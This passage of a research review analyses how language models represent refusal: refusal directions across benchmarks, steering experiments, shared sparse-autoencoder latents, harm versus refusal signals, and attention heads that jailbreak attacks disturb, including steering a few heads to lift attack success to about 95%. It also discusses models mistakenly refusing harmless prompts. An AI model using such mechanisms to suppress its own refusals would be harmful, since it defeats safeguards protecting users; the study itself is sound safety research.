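For each set, Joad and colleagues computed a difference in means at the answer-start position, using 32 prompts that the model refused and 32 harmless ones that it answered. Every set except XSTest used the same pool of harmless prompts, so the differences between those directions come from the refused prompts. The study covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B, but the published cosine similarities are for Gemma only. Here are some of them:

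| Direction | With help with crimes (SorryBench) | With general harm (WildGuardMix) | With indeterminate requests (CoCoNot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (SorryBench) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Inappropriate topics (SorryBench) | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Professional advice (SorryBench) | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Unsafe requests (CoCoNot) | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| XSTest | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Unsupported requests (CoCoNot) | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
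| Humanizing requests (CoCoNot) | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Incomplete requests (CoCoNot) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

Joad and colleagues describe 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, but the values range from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions fall into two groups, with seven from safety-related prompts, including XSTest, and four from prompts involving missing capability or underspecified requests. The published values average 0.71 for pairs within the safety group, 0.64 for pairs within the other group, and 0.42 for pairs with one direction from each.

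The gap is too large to be explained by sampling noise. When the researchers drew fresh sets of 32 prompts from one category and recomputed its direction, the resulting directions had cosines of 0.97 or higher with one another. But a cosine of 0.42 is still far above chance. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, like Gemma's, two random directions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

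The "over-refusal" direction probably doesn't measure over-refusal. The main text describes its prompts as harmless ones the model wrongly refuses, but an appendix puts XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts on the side the model should refuse. In a separate check that did use mistaken refusals, the direction from answered harmless prompts to refused harmless prompts had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual direction, which runs from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones.

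That is lower than almost any value in the table. It suggests, as Joad and colleagues also conclude, that much of what difference in means picks up is the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. However, the direction for mistaken refusals is less stable. Directions computed from different samples agree at 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the usual direction.

### Similar refusal rates, different reasons

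The researchers tested each direction on 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. They steered along each direction at increasing strengths. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 98% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added.

Llama and Qwen behaved similarly for all 11 directions except the one for incomplete requests. That direction brought Llama to only 65% on harmful prompts and 70% on harmless ones, and it left Qwen at 50% and 47%, about where it started.

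Comparing directions at full strength is a weak test, because any two directions that cause refusal look alike once the model refuses nearly everything. Lower strengths are more informative. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that Gemma refused:

| Direction | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Hate speech | 65 | 100 | 100 |
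| General harm | 59 | 99 | 100 |
| Indeterminate requests | 40 | 71 | 90 |
| Unsupported requests | 38 | 69 | 96 |
| Humanizing requests | 38 | 66 | 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 38 | 47 | 88 |

The safety directions need roughly half the strength of the others. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical behaviour in their main results emerges at high strength, as the curves converge. Oddly, at strength 10, the low end of the sweep, Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of harmless prompts, although the rate supposedly starts at 50% without steering.

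A single shared component could produce most of this pattern. The humanizing direction has a cosine of 0.41 with the crime direction, so adding 60 units of the humanizing direction moves an activation 60 × 0.41 ≈ 25 units along the crime direction. If Gemma's refusals depended only on how far steering moves an activation along the crime direction, this should have a similar effect to adding 30 units of the crime direction itself. Gemma refused 66% of harmless prompts in both cases.

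The arithmetic doesn't work for every direction. Adding thirty units of the professional-advice direction made Gemma refuse 82% of harmless prompts, more than the crime direction did, so the crime direction can't be the whole shared component. Still, two directions with a cosine of 0.4 can easily act on the same component.

The reason the model gives for refusing changes more clearly with the direction. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the humanizing direction replied that an AI assistant isn't capable of stealing. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it claimed not to understand.

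Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 harmful prompts per direction and had a judge model classify the reasons given for refusing. On Gemma, every refusal produced by the humanizing and unsupported directions cited the model's own limitations, while most refusals along the safety directions cited harm or ethics. The effect was weaker on the other models. Under the humanizing direction, safety was still the most common reason on Llama (48%) and Qwen (64%).

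### A shared core of latents

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a fixed direction, and $z_j$ is how strongly latent $j$ is active. For any one activation, nearly all the $z_j$ are zero. The dictionaries for Gemma contain 16,384 latents per layer.

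The researchers scored every latent by how much more often it fires on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A latent that fires on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones scores 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. For each set of prompts, they averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring latents and used each average to steer the model.

On Gemma, this raised the refusal rate to 71–100% on harmful prompts and 65–100% on harmless ones. Randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects. The results on Llama were less consistent. The latents for crime requests made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones.

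Directions can share latents without pointing the same way. For example, mixing two perpendicular latents in proportions (3, 1) and (1, 3) gives two directions that use the same latents but have a cosine of (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 0.6. Joad and colleagues think refusal works like this, with a core of shared latents and a tail of specialised ones that supply the style and subject matter. The specialised latents they found include ones for harassment, crime instructions and requests to transcribe audio.

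The evidence for the size of the core is weaker. The researchers listed the top 1,000 latents for each set of prompts and reported that 878 to 893 of them, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. This can't be right, because by their own counts some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 latents, and the overlap of all 11 lists can't be larger than the overlap of any two.

Even 731 shared latents out of 1,000 would be a lot, but part of the overlap may have little to do with refusal. Ten of the 11 comparisons use the same pool of harmless prompts. Latents also fire rarely, so a list of 1,000 may include many with scores near zero, whose order could depend on how the software breaks ties. The overlap between lists for an unrelated contrast would be a useful baseline. The steering results with ten latents are better evidence that the latents matter, but they don't show how many latents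 the categories share.

The labels also need care, because GPT-4 named each latent from the prompts that activated it most, so the name depended on which prompts GPT-4 saw. It labeled one latent "Malware and doxxing requests" from crime prompts, but labeled the same latent as a request to translate or transcribe attached media from CoCoNot prompts. The latent may represent something common to both, or have no simple meaning.

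### Topic and dataset style

Difference in means also picks up topic, so the categories might get different directions only because they cover different subjects. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort the refused prompts into 18 subject areas. Every category included many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11, so no category corresponds to a single topic. But the proportions of these subjects could still vary widely between categories, so topic could account for part of the difference between directions.

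They also rewrote prompts to change the type of refusal while keeping the topic, and rebuilt the direction from the rewritten prompts. They then compared how many of Gemma's refusals gave the intended reason with and without steering, on 50 harmful requests. Rewriting safety prompts as capability requests raised capability-based refusals from 6 to 26. The three rewrites towards safety raised safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be due to chance with 50 prompts. The other two rewrites did not increase refusals of the intended type. So one of the six rewrites clearly shows that the reason for refusing can change a direction while the topic stays the same.

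Dataset style looks like a bigger problem. CoCoNot's safety direction is closer to the directions for CoCoNot's indeterminate (0.72) and unsupported (0.69) requests than to WildGuardMix's safety direction (0.66). Joad and colleagues correctly point out that this direction still falls in the safety group, but the prompts' source evidently matters too.

The choice of harmless prompts may affect how similar the directions look. Nine of the directions subtract WildGuardMix prompts from another benchmark's prompts, so they could all share a component that reflects only how the writing in WildGuardMix differs from that in other benchmarks. The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions, which each compare prompts within one benchmark, have the lowest average cosines with the four capability and underspecification directions, at 0.24 and 0.12, compared with 0.48 for the SorryBench directions. Dataset style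 may therefore make safety and non-safety refusals look more alike than they are, and safety refusals from different benchmarks look less alike.

### Lack of knowledge, ambiguity and safety

Matched prompts can reduce these problems. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), Son, Kim and colleagues built 213 groups of four prompts. The prompts in each group share a topic and have similar wording. In one group, each prompt asks for a phone number. The model should decline to give a fictional character's number, because it doesn't exist, and a named neighbour's number, because it is private. It can answer the prompts about the Library of Congress and an apartment building's management office.

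Subtracting a model's activations on each answerable prompt from its activations on the matched refusal gives one direction for knowledge-based refusal and another for safety-based refusal. Son and colleagues tested three models, each in its original form and after extra training on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. In two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72.

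The researchers also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two. These values follow from the cosine, so they add no further evidence of sharing. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine $c$, each has a component of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ along the midline, which is 0.92 when $c$ = 0.70. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a component of 0.71.

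Matching may also have introduced another difference between refused and answerable prompts that is common to both kinds of refusal. In the phone-number example, both refused prompts name a person and both answerable ones name an institution. The instructions for generating the answerable prompts favoured public institutions, so the two directions may agree partly because both reflect the difference between people and institutions. Son and colleagues checked that the shared templates didn't explain the agreement, but that check doesn't rule this out.

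Son and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their matched controls was 81% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. Another explanation is that the probe trained on knowledge refusals mainly detects made-up names, which gives about 95% accuracy on knowledge prompts but hardly helps with safety prompts.

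The two kinds of refusal separate in the last few layers. There, the shared direction favours words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions contrasts words about availability with words about law and privacy. The researchers propose that the model first computes whether to refuse and then computes which reason to give. This fits the steering results on Gemma, where the direction mainly changed the reason, but measuring words near the output can't show when the model's refusal was determined.

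*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) added ambiguity as a third reason for declining. It used 64 pairs of prompts for each reason, and the two prompts in a pair differed only in the phrase that should make the model abstain. For ambiguity, "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" became "the film *Casino Royale*", which could refer to more than one film. For missing knowledge, a fictional entity replaced a real one, and for safety, a benign action replaced a harmful one.

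On Qwen3 4B, the paired directions changed abstention more than directions computed from independently collected datasets did. This supports the worry about dataset style, but the test prompts were constructed in the same paired way, which gives the paired directions an advantage.

Subtracting the direction for one kind of refusal also affected other kinds. With the safety direction subtracted, the model invented an actress for a fictional role, although it had previously said that it didn't recognise the character. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less on questions about unknown entities but hardly affected its refusal of harmful requests. Ambiguity therefore seems less closely related to safety than missing knowledge is.

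The cosines from the three studies vary enormously, even when they compare similar reasons:

| Study | Refusals compared | How the prompts match | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | General harm against missing capability or underspecified requests | Same pool of harmless prompts | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| Joad and colleagues | SorryBench harms against missing capability or underspecified requests | Same pool of harmless prompts | 0.33 to 0.67 |
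| Son and colleagues | Safety against missing knowledge | Same topic and similar wording throughout | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Itai and colleagues | Safety against missing knowledge | Same template within each pair | 0.19 |
| Itai and colleagues | Safety against ambiguity | Same template within each pair | 0.09 |

Itai and colleagues compared the most effective direction for each reason for refusing, and these directions came from different layers, which probably lowers the cosines. Son and colleagues reported the layer with the highest agreement, which probably raises theirs. The studies also used different models, so none of these numbers is a reliable measure of the true overlap between kinds of refusal. The steering results are more consistent, since all three studies found that a direction for one reason can affect refusals for another.

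### Why refusals of different harms can still look alike

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted harmfulness directions at the request position and refusal directions at the answer-start position. The harmfulness directions varied across risk categories, but the refusal directions were more similar to one another, which seems to conflict with the variety described above.

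Most of the conflict disappears when the same categories are compared. Zhao and colleagues compared kinds of harm, while Joad and colleagues also included other reasons for not complying. Within SorryBench, the directions for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics have cosines of 0.81 to 0.92, and adding professional advice lowers the minimum only to 0.73. The low values come mainly from comparing safety refusals with refusals due to missing capability or underspecified requests.

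The claim by Zhao and colleagues is also relative, since refusal directions can be more similar to each other than harmfulness directions are without being identical. Joad and colleagues measured only the answer-start position, so their results can't confirm that harmfulness varies more at the request position. The models also differ. Joad and colleagues' published cosines are for Gemma, while Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.

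### What this means for jailbreaks

Jailbreaks usually target safety refusals, so the similarity among those directions matters most. Suppose an attack moves an activation 10 units directly opposite to Gemma's crime direction. The activation's component falls by 9.2 units along the hate-speech direction and 7.3 along WildGuardMix's general harm direction, but only 4.1 along the humanizing direction. An attack that suppresses refusal for one kind of harm should therefore weaken it for most others, at least on this model. If the single-direction account fails for some jailbreaks, differences between kinds of harm are unlikely to be the reason.

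The other reasons for declining could still complicate the tests. In an example from Joad and colleagues, a question about destroying evidence gets a safety refusal, while a vaguer version that never mentions a crime gets a request for clarification. A jailbreak that hides the harm in a request could also lead the model to ask for clarification. The signal along the safety direction would then drop, even though the model hadn't given a harmful answer.

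A researcher would record this as a failed attack with a low refusal signal, which the single-direction account doesn't predict. It might explain some cases like those Lin and colleagues found on Llama-3 8B, where failed attacks moved the activations almost as far as successful ones. To find out, researchers would have to record why the model declined as well as whether it did.

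## Where in the model is harm recognised, and where is refusal decided?

Most refusal research measures activations at many layers but only at the answer-start position. Zhao and colleagues also measured them at the request position, the last token of the user's request. Only template tokens separate the two positions. Zhao and colleagues argue that activations at the request position mainly represent whether the request is harmful, while those at the answer-start position mainly represent whether the model will refuse.

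### Removing the template tokens

The researchers gave Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, with and without the template tokens that normally follow a request. The table shows the percentage that each model refused:

| Model | With template tokens | Without template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 96.0 | 58.9 |
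| Qwen2 7B | 98.0 | 81.3 |

Both conditions included the full harmful request, but Llama-3's refusal rate was 37 percentage points lower without the template. Zhao and colleagues infer that a model may not form its refusal signal until it reaches the template tokens.

A more mundane explanation is that chat models behave oddly when a prompt doesn't have the format they were trained on. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, saw a similar drop in two other models and attributed it to the unfamiliar format. But they also found that latents linked to refusal were most active on the template tokens, and much less active when those tokens were missing. So the template position seems to matter, but the drop in refusals is a poor measure of how much. The models also still refused most of the requests without the template.

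### Do activations group by harm or by refusal?

Harm and refusal are hard to tell apart in ordinary data, because models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at cases where models mistakenly answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones, such as a question about how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy.

At each layer and position, they computed the average activation $\mu$ for correctly refused harmful requests and for correctly answered harmless ones. They then checked which average each mistake was closer to:

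$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

A positive score means that activation $x$ is closer to the refused harmful requests. If activations group by harm, harmful requests that the model answered should score above zero and harmless requests that it refused should score below zero. If they group by refusal, the signs should be reversed.

In all three models, the average scores at the request position tracked whether the request was harmful. At the answer-start position, they tracked whether the model refused, from the early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only from later layers in Llama-2. The researchers also checked the neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of mistake were sorted by harm in every model.

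The results for individual requests are less consistent. Zhao and colleagues averaged the request-position score over all layers and used its sign to classify requests. This correctly labelled 78.5% to 100% of the wrongly refused harmless requests. For harmful requests that the models had answered, it correctly labelled 93.9% on Llama-2, but only 59.3% on Llama-3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. In many of the mislabelled cases, the model may have answered because it didn't represent the request as harmful.

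The choice of examples may also have helped produce the result. An appendix suggests that, for the request position, the researchers used harmful requests that the models answered when run without the template tokens. The models might normally refuse many of these requests, so it wouldn't be surprising if their activations resembled those of other refused requests.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested harm and alarming wording separately on Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 120 prompts for each combination. The model refused every harmful request even after the researchers removed the alarming words, and a probe for harm still gave these requests an average score of 0.98. The model also refused 59% of harmless requests with alarming words, which the probe scored at only 0.23, and 8% of plainly worded ones. This is evidence that the model represents harm separately from refusal, but it comes mainly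 from harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake. Jailbreaks depend on the opposite case, where a model answers a request that it represents as harmful.

### The reply-inversion test

Grouping shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues turned to steering. They took the harmfulness direction from the request position and the refusal direction from the answer-start position. On Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

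The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama-2. But nearly perpendicular directions can still act on the same mechanism, and both of these cause refusals. To separate them, the researchers needed a task in which recognising a request as harmful and tending to refuse would lead to different answers.

In the reply-inversion test, the request is followed by a question about whether it could cause harm. The model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, although "Certainly" usually opens a helpful answer and "No" sounds like a refusal. Adding a direction that makes the request seem more harmful should push the reply towards "Certainly", while adding one that only makes the model more inclined to refuse should leave it at "No".

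On Qwen2, the results were as follows:

| Request | Reply without steering | Change to the activations | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add harmfulness direction | Reply changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Add refusal direction | Reply stays "No" |
| Harmless | No | Subtract refusal direction | Reply tends to change to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | Reply changes to "No" |
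| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract refusal direction | Reply stays "Certainly" |

This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect on the reply. If the harmfulness direction were just a weaker version of the refusal direction, adding it would have kept the reply at "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it would have changed the reply to "Certainly". General damage to the model is also unlikely to explain the results, because adding and subtracting the harmfulness direction had opposite effects on the reply. Llama-3 gave similar results.

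Harmfulness directions vary by risk category, and this also affects the replies. For requests involving hate, harassment or violence, subtracting the direction for that category changed Qwen2's reply to "No" 100% of the time. Subtracting the direction for adult content also did so 100% of the time, but subtracting the one for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time.

The test has a flaw, though, because Zhao and colleagues varied where they intervened as well as which direction they used. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the harm question, but the refusal direction to every token, including the template. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when they restricted it to the earlier tokens, which fits their view that refusal forms late. They also adapted the question for each model, because these small models sometimes ignored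 it and answered the original request.

A later replication had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5 14B and 23% on Llama-3.1 8B, but the Llama result didn't hold up against a random-direction control. The same study found a cosine of only 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model, so at least the geometric separation extends beyond the older 7B and 8B models.

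One of Zhao and colleagues' results complicates their division between positions. They fine-tuned a model until it answered harmful requests, and its harmfulness score at the request position hardly changed. They computed a new direction at the answer-start position, from harmless requests to the harmful ones that the model now answered. The model refused neither group, so this direction shouldn't contain a refusal signal if that position represents only refusal. Yet adding it to the model's activations on harmless requests caused high rates of refusal. Activations at the answer-start position apparently still contain something that can trigger refusal, even when the model complies.

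### How harm latents affect refusal latents

Harm and refusal can be separate in the model even if one feeds into the other. Yeo and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to test for such a link in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the ten latents closest to the refusal direction. They then estimated how much each one affected the first word of the model's answer, and kept the 20 most influential across all layers.

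They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama were on the list for every category. Yeo and colleagues reasoned that these shared latents represent refusal itself, while latents that appeared for only some categories represent particular kinds of harm. Suppressing the shared latents led to more harmful answers than suppressing the category-specific ones, even when the category-specific ones matched the request.

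The researchers tested whether the harm latents feed into the refusal latents by suppressing the harm latents and measuring the refusal latents on the template tokens. They also tracked the probability that the answer would begin with "I", the usual first word of a refusal. As a comparison, they suppressed a random set containing 100 times as many latents.

| Model | Drop in refusal latents, harm latents suppressed | Drop in refusal latents, random latents suppressed | Drop in probability of "I", harm latents suppressed | Drop in probability of "I", random latents suppressed |
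|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 51% | 19% | 0.37 | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that the harm latents help activate the refusal latents. But the intervention reversed the harm latents instead of just switching them off, so the effect in the table is probably larger than their normal contribution. Even then, the refusal latents kept about half their activation, so they must have other inputs, which could include harm latents that the search missed.

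The study shows that some latents influence others further along in the model, but it is less clear that the two groups correspond exactly to refusal and harm. A latent that responds to harm in general would appear in all seven lists, so the researchers would count it as a refusal latent. The search could also easily miss a harm latent that points in a different direction from refusal, because all the candidates had to be close to the refusal direction. The two sets were about equally close to that direction, with average cosines of 0.23 for the refusal latents and 0.19 for the harm latents.

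### Tracing the refusal signal through attention heads

Yin, Han and Li (2026) asked in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* which parts of the model build up the refusal signal and which of those parts an attack disturbs. They studied attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention. Each head selects which tokens to read, applies a linear transformation to what it reads, and adds the result to the residual stream. Llama-3 8B has 32 heads per layer.

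They extracted a refusal direction $r$ at layer 12 of Llama-3 8B and layer 14 of Llama-2 7B, then worked backwards. If a matrix $W$ transforms an input $x$, the component of the output along $r$ can be read directly from the input:

$$\langle Wx, r \rangle = \langle x, W^\top r \rangle$$

For example, let $W$ turn $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(2x_2, x_1)$, and let $r = (1, 0)$. Then $W^\top r = (0, 2)$. The input $(3, 4)$ becomes $(8, 3)$, whose component along $r$ is 8. The dot product of the original input with $W^\top r$ is also 8, since $3 \times 0 + 4 \times 2 = 8$. Repeating this multiplication by the transpose from layer to layer gives every earlier head its own direction. The head's output along that direction is its score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the refusal signal.

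The estimate is rough because it leaves out the MLPs and the model's normalisation steps. The published procedure also traces the signal only through successive heads, so it omits the direct route, in which an early head's output stays in the residual stream until layer 12.

The attacks included optimised suffixes, a genetic algorithm that mutates prompts, rewriting by an attacker model, and long prompts filled with examples of compliance. From about 10,000 attack samples per model, the researchers kept only those where the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked version. This left 378 pairs for Llama-2 7B, 176 for Llama-3 8B and 40 for a preliminary check on Llama-3 70B.

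They looked for heads whose scores at the answer-start position clearly differed between harmful and harmless requests, and then checked how the attacks changed those scores:

| Model | Heads examined | Stable under attack | Weakened by attack | Strengthened by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama-3 8B | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1,728 | 200 | 62 | 83 |

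In the two smaller models, over 60% of the weakened heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the strengthened heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. The counts depend heavily on the cutoff for a "clear" difference. On Llama-3 8B, a slightly stricter cutoff gives 7 weakened and 8 strengthened heads, and a slightly looser one gives 45 and 51.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the weakened heads matter by pushing those heads' outputs away from refusal while the model read plain harmful requests. Altering just eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95.0% on Llama-3 8B and 81.6% on Llama-2 7B. Altering all the weakened heads gave rates of 99.5% and 83.7%, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% for the same number of random heads.

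Disturbing a few early attention heads is therefore enough to make these models comply, though real attacks may also work in other ways. Llama-3 70B was harder to disrupt. In a test with only 50 requests, altering eight heads barely changed the attack success rate, and it took about 40 to reach 97%.

Yin and colleagues also found that much of the activity in the middle layers remains during a successful attack. The average size of the heads' activations there was 56% of its value for plain harmful requests on Llama-2 7B, and 72% on Llama-3 8B. Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced the remaining activity by 18% and 14%, respectively. The researchers conclude that attacks bypass the model's representation of harm without erasing it.

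That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. The average ignores sign, so a head that pushes against refusal counts as much as one that pushes towards it. Most of the surviving activity remained after the researchers suppressed the strengthened heads, so its main source is still unknown. The researchers call these signals "harmful features", but they measured them using the refusal direction at the answer-start position, not the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues.

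It is also unclear what the strengthened heads respond to. Yin and colleagues split each head's score into one part from the harmful request and another from the text the attack added. Both groups of heads responded about equally to the request. The added text lowered the weakened heads' scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised the strengthened heads' scores by about the same amount. The strengthened heads might therefore be detecting text that looks like a jailbreak, whether or not the request inside it is harmful. Putting harmless requests inside the same attack text would test this, but the head comparison didn't include any.

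There is better evidence that some information about harm survives in the model's activations even when its answers don't reflect it. The researchers built a detector that reads a wider set of heads, and compared it with checking whether the model refused. On SALAD-Bench, a benchmark of attacks, the detector scored 0.976 with Gemma 2B, while the model's own refusals scored 0.270, where 1 is perfect.

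### What a drop in the refusal signal leaves out

Models differ in the layers at which their harm and refusal signals are separate. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) found the two signals entangled in early layers and separate in deeper ones, and *HARC* (2026) also found that their similarity changes with depth. In the multilingual model in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), they were almost perpendicular at every layer. The harm signal was weak and peaked at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing up to layer 18. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 had no lasting effect on the output, so the strong link between harm and refusal in Llama-3 may not hold in every model.

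Later layers can also change the outcome after the harm signal has formed. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied a model that can skip some layers to save computation. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, a probe at layer 16 would rank the harmful one higher about 95% of the time. Yet in some examples, running or skipping a single later layer determined whether the model refused. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

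In reasoning models, the delay between recognising harm and refusing can be much longer. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) examined six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Harmfulness remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs added a strong refusal signal only when the final answer began. Measuring at the last template token, before the reasoning starts, could miss most of that signal.

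"The jailbreak suppressed the refusal direction" is therefore an incomplete explanation. Suppose a plain harmful request gives a harmfulness signal of 5 at the request position and a refusal signal of 5 at the answer-start position. One attack disguises the request, and both signals fall to 1. Another leaves the harmfulness signal at 5 but stops later layers from using it, so only the refusal signal falls to 1. Measuring only the refusal signal would give the same result for both attacks.

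The restoration test of Yu and colleagues wouldn't distinguish them either, because raising the refusal signal back to 5 could make the model refuse in both cases, even though the attacks interfered with different stages.

The difference matters for choosing a defence. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests hidden in encoded text, points out that a model that no longer represents the harm may need more or better safety training data, while one that represents it but doesn't act on it needs a repair to the link between harm and refusal. Refusal rates can't show which problem a model has. The researchers tried to find out by probing the model's activations, but withdrew the analysis because the probe wasn't reliable enough.

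## Is refusal encoded nonlinearly?

If a model doesn't encode refusal along a straight line through activation space, the refusal signal could be misleading, and a jailbreak might work without lowering it. Several researchers say that refusal is nonlinear, but "nonlinear" can refer to at least three different claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

One claim is that the activations for harmful and harmless requests form curves or clusters instead of two plain clouds. To support this, a researcher has to find these shapes in the original activation space, which has thousands of dimensions, and not just in a two-dimensional plot of it.

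Another claim is that no flat surface separates the activations that lead to refusal from those that lead to an answer. A linear probe can only draw a flat surface, so the evidence would be a nonlinear probe that predicts refusal clearly better than a linear one on new prompts. Showing that the activations form curved shapes doesn't settle this, because a flat surface can still separate two curved shapes.

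The last claim is that later layers combine signals in a way no weighted sum can reproduce, for instance by triggering refusal only when two signals are both high. Attention and MLPs make the model nonlinear, but whether refusal depends on this nonlinearity is an open question. A researcher could test this by changing two signals separately and then together, and checking whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

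Refusal rates are a poor measure for that test, because the threshold between refusing and answering can by itself stop the separate effects from adding up. The made-up model that refuses whenever $p + q$ is above 4 would answer a request at (3, 3) after losing either signal. Losing both therefore has no further effect on refusal, even though the model only sums the two signals. A graded measure, such as the model's scores for possible opening words, would avoid this problem. Wollschläger and colleagues found perpendicular directions that affect each other in later layers, but this doesn't prove the claim either, since a purely linear layer can produce that effect.

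### Pictures of harmful and harmless activations

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, concluded that refusal is inherently nonlinear. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through six small chat models, recorded the last token's activations at every layer, and compressed them with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together, but they distort larger distances.

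They then scored how well the two groups separated in the compressed data. A score of 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. The table gives the best score for each method, with the layer where it occurred:

| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) | −0.45, layer 12 | −0.62, layer 9 | −0.69, layer 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | −0.51, layer 24 | −0.60, layer 11 | −0.80, layer 15 |
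| Qwen2 0.5B (24 layers) | −0.46, layer 1 | −0.73, layer 5 | −0.87, layer 5 |
| Qwen2 1.5B (28 layers) | −0.44, layer 4 | −0.71, layer 2 | −0.89, layer 18 |
| Bloom 560M (24 layers) | −0.41, layer 5 | −0.60, layer 23 | −0.65, layer 22 |
| Bloom 3B (30 layers) | −0.40, layer 6 | −0.63, layer 28 | −0.66, layer 25 |

The nonlinear methods separated the groups better in every model, which is the main argument for nonlinearity. Some plots also showed smaller clusters within a group, such as several clumps of harmful instructions at layer 11 of Qwen2 1.5B.

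Hildebrandt and colleagues also report that the groups separate differently across model families. In Qwen2 they separate within the first few layers. In Bloom they separate best around layers 5 and 6 and then move back together. In Llama they start out mixed and separate gradually with depth.

t-SNE is known to exaggerate clusters. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no clustering, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged.

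Suppose points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 2 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.20. Points in different groups were twice as far apart as points in the same group and are now only about 1.5% farther apart, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot.

The proof doesn't cover UMAP. However, *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes the two methods as closely related, and both tend to pull clusters apart. A separation score computed on their output is therefore biased towards them over PCA.

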